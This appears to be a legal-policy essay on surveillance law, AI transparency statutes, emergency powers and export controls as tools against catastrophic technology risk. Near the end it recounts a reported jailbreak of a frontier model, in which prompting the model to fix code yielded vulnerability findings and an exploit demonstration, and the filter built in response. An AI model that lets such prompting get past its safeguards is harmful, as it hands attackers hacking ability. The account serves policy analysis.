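Inspectors need a list of sites to visit. The state would have no such list if anyone with ordinary equipment could cause a catastrophe, which is why Bostrom proposed monitoring everyone. No court has ruled on surveillance that extreme, but European courts have set detailed limits on the bulk surveillance that governments already carry out.

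In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that British intelligence was intercepting huge volumes of internet traffic and searching it with selectors, such as email addresses. Campaign groups and journalists complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the court held that bulk interception does not in itself violate the right to private life, and accepted that states need it to discover unknown threats. It also found that the intrusion grows at each stage, from collecting the traffic to searching it, reading the results and keeping or sharing them.

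States therefore need what the court called end-to-end safeguards. A body independent of the government must authorise an operation before it starts, and officials must assess at every stage whether the next step is necessary and proportionate. An independent authority must supervise the operation, and people who suspect the state has intercepted their messages must be able to get an independent review. The law must also specify the grounds for interception and set rules for selecting, sharing and deleting material.

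The British system failed in three respects. A government minister approved the warrants, the applications did not identify the categories of selectors that analysts would use, and analysts could search for a named person without separate internal approval. By the time of the judgment, Britain had passed a law that requires a judge to approve a minister's warrant.

The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about laws that make telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications. These records show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down an EU directive that required companies to store such records for between six months and two years, because it covered practically the whole population without requiring any link to a crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court set out what national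 laws may require.

| Records kept | To fight serious crime | Against a serious threat to national security |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | No | Yes, under a temporary order that a court or independent body can review |
| Traffic and location data for particular people or places | Yes, for a limited time | Yes |
| Everyone's internet addresses | Yes, for a limited time | Yes |
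| Subscribers' names and contact details | Yes | Yes |

A threat to national security must be genuine, and present or foreseeable. In a 2022 case about an Irish murderer's phone records, the court refused to treat even very serious crime as such a threat.

### What a catastrophic threat would change

Suppose an intelligence service learned that a group had a workable recipe for a pandemic virus and was looking for a laboratory. An EU government could probably order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for some months and have it screened automatically for suspicious patterns. The US Supreme Court said in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) that police may not stop every driver to look for drugs, but could almost certainly set up a suitable roadblock to prevent an imminent terrorist attack.

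A government would find it much harder to justify general data retention if it knew only that someone might one day misuse a technology. The Court of Justice requires solid grounds for believing there is a threat and does not allow general retention to become systematic. This rule was designed for temporary threats and fits badly with a permanent catastrophic risk. France ordered general retention for a year in October 2021, citing the danger to national security, and renewed the order in each of the next three years. Such renewals can make a temporary power permanent while formally respecting the limit.

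Bostrom's freedom tags would be unlawful in the EU however grave the threat, because they record what people say. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life, and no benefit can justify such a violation. American law has no rule about the essence of a right, but a federal appeals court ruled against a milder scheme in 2021. Baltimore had flown aircraft that photographed about 90 per cent of the city for much of the day, so that police could trace people's movements to and from crime scenes. The judges held, by eight to seven, that looking through the stored images was a search and needed a warrant.

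Courts are more likely to uphold monitoring of materials than monitoring of people. A rule that makes DNA synthesis companies check the sequences they sell and record the buyers affects only customers who want synthetic DNA. But it would miss a weapon made from household goods, which is the case Bostrom worries about most. Under the courts' rules, a government can do little about that case until it has some evidence of a plot.

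### California's training data law

Governments can also get information by making companies publish it. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train any system that Californians can use. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their rough size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models released since 2022.

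xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was too vague. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, by its own account, revealed no secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

The outcome depended largely on which free speech test applied. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026), Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three possibilities:

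- Strict scrutiny is the starting point for laws that dictate what someone must say.
- The *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and must not be more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and do not impose an undue burden.

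On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law while the case continued. He found that the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries it requires help customers choose between competing models. He applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries.

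But Bernal also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". California won because xAI had to show that success was likely, not just possible. The ruling is therefore a weak endorsement of AB 2013, and xAI might still prove that the summaries do little for consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to.

xAI's trade secret claim failed because it was too abstract. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI wrote about AI companies in general and never alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. A more specific claim would have some support. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation for revealing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential, but not if the company knew the disclosure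 rules when it submitted the secrets. California's AB 2013 covers models that developers trained before the law existed, which helps xAI.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that "consumer curiosity" is not a good enough reason to compel speech (MLex, *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court*, 2026). California answers that facts which help people choose a product are "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute sides with the state in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, although it exists to defend free speech. xAI put its case to the court on 18 November, and the judges had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training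 data?*, 2026).

### Facts, forecasts and SB 53

While that appeal was pending, another Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws that businesses had challenged as compelled speech. On 9 November 2026, it let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that it was probably unconstitutional to make companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or assess their own financial risks from climate change.

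Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges treated a company's own figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, but applied strict scrutiny to the other two requirements. They did so because data about other companies would often be estimates, and a risk report forces a company to make uncertain predictions and express judgments on a politically contested subject. The state could have encouraged voluntary reports instead. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that the ruling is preliminary and that either side may ask for a rehearing.

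The decision matters for SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. The largest developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office also receives regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally.

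SB 53 treats trade secrets more carefully than AB 2013. Developers may redact them from what they publish if they describe and justify the redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. Sokhansanj calls this a safety valve that makes a claim for compensation less likely, though it may also leave the public knowing less. A developer could redact too much, and outsiders would have trouble telling.

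Allowing redactions does not resolve the free speech objection. The objection is stronger against published risk assessments than against incident reports, which are mostly factual, or frameworks, which mostly describe what a developer already does, because the assessments resemble the forecasts in the climate case. California can reply that a developer is describing tests of its own product, and that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It would still need evidence that voluntary reports are inadequate. The legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring only test results, such as how many novices completed a laboratory task with a model's help, and leaving readers to judge what the results mean.

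Sending reports only to the government helps keep them secret but may not lower the level of scrutiny courts apply. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses write reports on risks to children, although the state would have kept those reports confidential. The judges objected to making companies give opinions about harmful content.

### A register of computing clusters

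Suppose Congress wants to know who could train a frontier model, so it requires anyone who runs a computing cluster above a set capacity to register with the Commerce Department. They must report the cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, and the customers who rent a large share of it. A customer who starts a very large training run must report that separately. Inspectors may visit to check these reports. Federal officials ordered similar reports in 2023 under the Defense Production Act, but a permanent register should have its own statute.

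The register has a good precedent in banking. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that banks must report large cash transactions to the Treasury. Justice Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that reports reaching much further into people's affairs would raise serious privacy questions. Congress should therefore ask owners only for facts they already have. A company that rents out chips knows the customer's name and bill but may not know what the customer is training, and the climate ruling suggests that making one company collect or estimate another's data is hard to justify. Asking the customer directly avoids that problem. Congress should also not ask anyone to predict whether a training run will produce a dangerous model.

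The agency could choose registered clusters for inspection at random, with larger clusters more likely to be chosen, and get an administrative warrant if an owner refuses. If it demands records without a warrant, *Patel* requires that the owner first have a chance to object. A training run may last only weeks, so the statute should require owners to preserve their logs during the dispute. Inspectors who want to read a customer's code or data should need a warrant that specifically names that material, because they can check a cluster's size without reading it.

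Finding an unregistered cluster would require other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity bills and aerial photographs. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. Once the agency had enough evidence that a particular building housed an unregistered cluster, it could apply for a criminal search warrant.

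Chips that constantly report their location or activity would be more effective but also easier to challenge in court. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring electronic devices that record truck drivers' hours, relying on trucking's long history of regulation. In 2023 another appeals court struck down a rule requiring GPS trackers on charter fishing boats. It held that the fisheries statute did not authorise the trackers and that the agency had not properly answered privacy concerns. Congress would have to authorise chip tracking explicitly and explain why periodic inspections were not enough.

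The register would also become more intrusive as AI improves. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, the agency will have to lower its threshold to keep track of those models. The register would then cover universities and small firms, and eventually people with powerful computers at home, where the Fourth Amendment protects privacy most strongly.

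## Emergency powers and why they fit lasting risks badly

A register of computing clusters would need a standing power, which Congress would have to create by passing a law. A government that fears a catastrophe may not want to wait, and in most legal systems it can use emergency powers instead, for example to close premises or take property. But the risk from a technology that nobody can uninvent may never end, so a government that relies on emergency powers will either lose the legal authority for its restrictions or stay in a state of emergency indefinitely.

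### How emergency clauses work

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend (or "derogate from") some of its treaty obligations in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Each measure must be strictly required by the situation, and the state must tell the Council of Europe what it has done and why. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, sets nearly the same condition for derogation. South Africa's constitution has an emergency clause, while Canada and the United States rely on ordinary statutes.

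| Law | Trigger | Who declares | Duration | Rights that stay protected | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention, art. 15 | A threat to the life of the nation | The national government | No fixed limit | Life (except in lawful acts of war); no torture, slavery or retroactive punishment | National courts, then the court in Strasbourg |
| UN covenant, art. 4 | The same | The state, by official proclamation | Temporary, with no fixed limit | A longer list, including freedom of thought and religion | A UN committee that cannot enforce its views |
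| South Africa, s. 37 | A threat to the life of the nation, where an emergency is needed to restore peace and order | The president, under an act of parliament | 21 days, then up to three months at a time | Life and dignity in full, and parts of other rights | Any competent court |
| Canada, Emergencies Act | An urgent, temporary crisis that no other law can deal with | The cabinet | 30 to 120 days, renewable | The whole Charter of Rights | Parliament, a compulsory inquiry and the courts |
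| United States, National Emergencies Act | Undefined | The president | One year, renewable | All constitutional rights | Congress, subject to a veto; courts seldom question the declaration |

The two treaties differ most on whether emergency measures must be temporary. *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), by the UN Human Rights Committee, reads the covenant as allowing only "exceptional and temporary" measures. The Strasbourg court has never required an emergency to be temporary, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023). It accepted that terrorism in Northern Ireland created an emergency lasting many years. The court requires the danger to be actual or imminent, but a state need not wait for disaster to strike. It also gives governments wide freedom to decide whether an emergency exists.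 It rarely finds that a government has failed to show one, though it did so when Armenia used emergency powers against demonstrations in Yerevan.

A European government could therefore probably treat a dangerous technology as an emergency for years if it could show that an attack or accident was close. France's experience suggests how such powers spread. After the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, parliament extended a state of emergency six times over two years and then moved several of the powers into ordinary law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* (2026) lists a case about people whom officials confined to their homes under the same emergency on suspicion of planning violence at a climate summit.

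Most restrictions on technology do not need a derogation. The UN Human Rights Committee thinks the restrictions ordinarily allowed on rights such as free movement are generally sufficient even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident. Closing a laboratory or stopping a training run mainly affects property, trade and research, which a state may already limit if it acts proportionately. The government could act faster by declaring an emergency, but it would seldom need to suspend a right.

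South Africa's drafters had lived through the emergencies of the 1980s, when the apartheid government detained tens of thousands of people. Section 37 of the constitution they wrote requires a majority of all members of the National Assembly to approve the first extension of a state of emergency, and 60 per cent to approve each later one. For Covid-19, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under a 2002 statute. A minister could extend it month by month without a parliamentary vote, and the government kept it in force for just over two years. A strict emergency clause therefore restrains a government very little if an easier statute is available. Courts could still review the Covid-19 rules under the ordinary limits, however, because the statute suspended no rights.

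### Canada's convoy rulings

Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) defines a national emergency as "an urgent and critical situation of a temporary nature" that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. A permanent danger does not meet this definition, however grave it is. Under the Act, disease, accidents and natural disasters can justify a public welfare emergency, which lasts 90 days, and threats to national security can justify a public order emergency, which lasts 30. The cabinet can renew either more than once, but it must first review every order it has made. The Act would easily cover the escape of an engineered virus, but probably not the existence of a method for making one.

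Canada's cabinet first used the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022, after protesters against pandemic rules had blocked central Ottawa with trucks for more than two weeks and closed several border crossings. It banned some assemblies and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. It ended the emergency nine days later.

The compulsory inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold. A Federal Court judge disagreed in January 2024, and three appeal judges unanimously upheld that ruling two years later. *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal's summary of its judgment, gives two main grounds. First, the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a threat to national security existed, or that existing laws could not resolve the situation. Second, the measures violated the Charter, partly because banks had to report customers'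 property to the authorities without a warrant.

The Act takes its definition of a security threat from the statute on Canada's intelligence service, and that definition requires serious violence or the threat of it. Police had found guns at a blockade in Coutts, Alberta, but the government's written reasons dealt mainly with harm to the economy. The intelligence service had advised that the protests did not threaten the security of Canada. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary whose author assisted one of the challengers, reports that a senior official asked for another assessment on the day of the declaration, but nobody prepared one before the cabinet acted.

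The judges largely deferred to the cabinet on whether to use the Act once its conditions were met, but much less on the conditions themselves. The government calls this "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" and says it "neuters the Act", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The complaint about hindsight is only partly fair, because the appeal court asked whether the cabinet had reasonable grounds when it decided, and the evidence it took from the later inquiry included information ministers had at the time. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal. Written arguments will continue into May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date.

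If the ruling stands, a Canadian government will need more than a plausible forecast to declare an emergency over a technology. The appeal court wanted "compelling and credible" information and gave little weight to speculation about what might happen if the protests continued. Mass death from a pathogen would fit the definition of serious violence far better than blocked trade did. But a cabinet that declared an emergency against its own experts' assessment, without asking for a second one, would probably lose in court again.

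### Emergencies by presidential declaration

The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so nearly all of the president's emergency powers come from Congress. Elizabeth Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025), counts 137 statutory powers that a president can use after declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. They include powers to take over communications facilities and control domestic transport. The Act does not define an emergency. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which only requires notifying Congress and publishing a notice in the Federal Register.

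Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes cannot bind a president, and Congress now has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a president supported by 34 senators can keep an emergency going. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency over a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions.

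Goitein, who works at the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns to limit these powers, finds little abuse before then. Apart from economic sanctions, earlier presidents had made only five declarations under the Act, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, while Biden declared eleven in four years. Goitein says most of Trump's nine bypassed Congress on matters such as energy and trade. Courts have been reluctant to decide whether an emergency existed.

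Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 more often than any other emergency law. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the first, which President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979. Presidents also used the Act to keep American export controls in force for most of the period from 2001 to 2018, after the statute that authorized them had lapsed.

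In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on nearly all imports, citing drug trafficking and the trade deficit. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. It did not decide whether either threat was a real emergency. Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, and quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains, only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

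The administration imposed replacement tariffs within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. It used a section of an ordinary trade law that caps such tariffs at 15 per cent and 150 days, so a standing power with limits was quick enough.

Under the ruling, the president can still block foreign transactions. IEEPA could probably stop a foreign buyer from acquiring equipment for making pathogens, but it would not apply to an American laboratory working with its own money and materials. The Act also protects the exchange of publications and other "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that protection to block an attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA. A developer that published its model weights for anyone to download would have a similar defence. The TikTok ban that the Supreme Court later upheld came from an ordinary statute.

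### The Defense Production Act and AI

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and has repeatedly extended it, but the Act does not depend on a declared emergency. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains the two parts that matter for AI. Title VII lets the government collect information from industry. Title I lets the president prioritise defence orders, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities.

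In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their largest training runs, their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. The reporting duty initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act could support a permanent reporting system. Because a later president can revoke such an order, it is a weak basis for monitoring a danger that will last through several presidencies.

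The government then threatened to use Title I. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or face an order under the Act. Anthropic did not want the military to use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

Rozenshtein argues that the legal answer depended on what the government demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, it could say that it was buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here. A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would be harder to defend, because the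 retrained model would look much more like a new product and the company could argue that the government was compelling it to express values it rejects. Hegseth could still get what he wanted without a court ruling if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour.

Congress designed the Act to increase supplies of goods such as steel or vaccines, and it is poorly suited to restricting a technology. A president might use the allocation power to direct scarce chips away from a dangerous project, but the Act allows control of the general civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to national defence. Hegseth's threat shows that an official can also use the Act's wording to push a developer towards fewer safeguards. Because the Act does not state which risks officials should reduce, its effect on AI safety depends almost entirely on who is president.

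### How deference declined during the pandemic

The Covid-19 cases show what can happen in court when an emergency lasts. In May 2020 the Supreme Court refused, 5–4, to lift California's limits on attendance at worship (*South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that elected officials deserve broad latitude when acting amid medical uncertainty. In July the Court, again 5–4, left in place a Nevada rule that capped worship services at 50 people but let casinos fill half their capacity.

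In November, the Court voted five to four in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* to block New York's limits on attendance at worship. The state had capped services at 10 people in its worst-hit zones and 25 in the next-worst, even in churches that could seat more than a thousand, while many shops had no such cap. The majority said the Constitution cannot be "put away and forgotten" even in a pandemic.

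Part of the change came from Justice Barrett replacing Justice Ginsburg a month earlier. The November majority consisted of Barrett and the four justices who had dissented in May. Roberts's votes are better evidence that time mattered. He dissented in November because New York had already relaxed the limits for the groups that sued. In February 2021 he voted to lift California's complete ban on indoor worship in most of the state, writing that deference, "though broad, has its limits". He still voted to let the state cap attendance and forbid singing, since judges had less reason to doubt its experts on those points.

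Justice Kavanaugh's votes on evictions followed a similar pattern. In June 2021 he thought the federal health agency had exceeded its authority by banning many evictions, but he voted to leave the ban in place because it had only a few weeks left. The agency then issued a new ban, and in August he joined the majority that ended it. A judge may tolerate a legally doubtful measure because it will expire soon, but probably won't do so again if the government replaces it with another.

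The government's case for emergency powers weakens as an emergency goes on. In the first weeks, officials have little evidence and no time to write careful rules. A year later they can compare results and treat similar places alike, and a judge will ask why they have not. A government that used emergency orders against a technology would face the same question, even if the danger were as great as on the first day. Courts do not always become stricter, though. In the Northern Ireland cases, the European Court of Human Rights was still accepting, well into the 1990s, the British government's view that an emergency existed.

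### Four theories tested against a lasting danger

Legal scholars wrote the main modern theories of emergency power after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. They mostly had in mind a sudden shock followed by a return to normal.

Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), worries that frightened legislatures will keep renewing emergency powers. Under his scheme, the president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of Congress could then authorise two months, but the next two months would need 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent. The effect is the reverse of the American statute, since after six months just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency by voting against renewal. South Africa's 60 per cent rule was one of his models.

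The rising majorities rest on the assumption that a danger fades if nothing happens, which is wrong for a rare catastrophe. Suppose legislators think it equally likely that a technology carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of disaster or no risk at all. After six months without a disaster, they should still put the chance that it is dangerous at 49.9 per cent, because even a dangerous technology would be unlikely to cause a disaster in that time. Yet the vote needed to keep the controls would have risen from just over half to 80 per cent.

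Ackerman's scheme does have a useful side effect. From the third month, it would take fewer votes to pass an ordinary law than to renew the emergency, so the government would have a reason to seek a standing power. But the government might copy the emergency powers into that law unchanged.

*Chaos and Rules* (Oren Gross, 2003) proposes leaving the law as it is and accepting that officials may sometimes break it. They must openly admit what they did, and the public then decides whether to punish them or forgive them, for instance through a pardon or re-election. This avoids stretching the law to cover an extreme case. It could suit an official who breaks into a private laboratory to destroy a virus that someone is about to release, but it cannot work for a licensing agency, which would have to break the law every working day and hope for forgiveness each time. Companies would not know which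 rules they had to follow. If the controls prevented a disaster, voters would have little basis for judging whether the illegal acts had been necessary.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), argue that courts should defer heavily to the executive during an emergency. The executive has more information and can act faster, and they see no reason to think that judges would balance security against liberty any better. Normal review can resume once a danger has passed, so review would never resume under a permanent one. The executive's speed also matters much less after the first months, because courts then have time to hear experts. Its information advantage lasts longer, because governments and AI companies may know things about unreleased models that no outsider does. That advantage is a reason to give judges access to secret evidence rather than to leave the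 executive's conclusions unchecked for decades.

David Dyzenhaus argues in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that officials must justify emergency measures publicly and that judges or other independent bodies must test the justification. He warns against legal "grey holes", where some controls exist on paper but officials can do much as they please. He considers these worse than open lawlessness because they make arbitrary power look legal. The yearly renewal of American emergencies comes close to a grey hole, while the Canadian rulings are nearer to the scrutiny he calls for. A director of one of the Canadian challengers said that legal thresholds "do not bend, much less break, in exigent circumstances", as quoted in JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026).

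Dyzenhaus's approach suits a lasting danger best, because officials can keep giving reasons for as long as the danger lasts. But it depends on judges being willing to examine those reasons closely. A court that accepted the same paragraph about catastrophic risk every year would create the grey hole he fears. The approach also gives little guidance on how much liberty to give up for how much safety, so a government could give honest reasons for controls that were far too strict.

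### The case for keeping emergency powers in reserve

A standing law cannot cover everything. Suppose someone steals a frontier model that can design pathogens and starts running copies on rented servers around the country. A licensing agency has power over the developer, but perhaps none over the thief's customers or the data centres, and officials may have only hours to find the copies and switch them off. Goitein accepts that Congress cannot always act as fast as a crisis requires. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, one of the groups that won the convoy case, calls emergency powers "necessary in extreme circumstances".

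Openly declaring an emergency can also protect rights. The legal scholar Alan Greene argued in Strasbourg Observers in April 2020 that European states should derogate from the Convention because of the pandemic. He worried that if governments locked down whole populations under the ordinary limits on rights, courts would have to read those limits more broadly, and the broader reading would outlast the pandemic. A declaration keeps exceptional measures separate from normal law. Most European states did not derogate. The argument is strong for lockdowns but weaker for controls on a laboratory, because ordinary law can usually justify those without a broader reading.

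Emergency powers held in reserve also let legislators write narrower standing laws. If the licensing statute is the only law available in a crisis, its drafters will want to give the agency sweeping powers just in case. With a separate emergency law, they can limit the agency to routine work such as tests and inspections.

For this to work, the trigger has to be a change in the danger, such as a theft, an outbreak or a newly discovered method of attack, and not just the technology's continued existence. Officials could then isolate a laboratory or shut down a set of servers while the legislature decides whether the change calls for a new law. Canada's time limits would give Parliament 30 or 90 days before the cabinet had to renew the emergency, which is long enough to pass a short statute if most members want one.

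## Export controls as an off switch: the 2026 suspension of two AI models

In June 2026, American officials learned of a way around the safeguards on a new frontier model. Such a change in danger can justify emergency action, but the officials used a standing power under export law, which can take effect within hours, rather than declaring an emergency. Anthropic then shut down its two most capable models for all customers worldwide.

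### Eighteen days in June

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, told officials to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the American drug regulator. But nothing in the signed order's section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another section left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

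A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the public, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners could use it, for defensive security work. In April, Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at finding flaws in software (Fortune, 2026).

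Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

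On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in his second letter that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Fable stayed blocked until 30 June, when the department withdrew the controls on both models. In return Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

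### Two accounts of the danger

The government did not publish its evidence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the fullest version of its case, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. He said that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials issued the export order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. The administration also feared that military or intelligence agencies in China and Russia would misuse such models.

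Anthropic's own statements support part of this. It has written that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable is the same model with filters added, so anyone who fully defeated the filters would get that ability.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. Anthropic said it consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and had turned up a few minor weaknesses that were already known. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

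Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

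The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic tested whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything beyond the tools they already had, and found that it did not. Officials could reasonably ask what the jailbreak implied about the filters, since these also restricted access to far more dangerous abilities. But one narrow bypass is weak evidence that a universal one exists, and the fix made before the order was withdrawn addressed only the narrow technique. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in its test results, but it named the models it had compared, so the government could dispute specific comparisons.

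### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department permanent power to require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing lists of controlled items and restricted buyers. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company needs a licence for a particular export. A letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. BIS has increasingly used these letters, and sent them to the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

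The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert an item to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

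The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the rule treats the company as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a French engineer opens a controlled design file in San Francisco, that counts as an export to France. The rule doesn't treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals.

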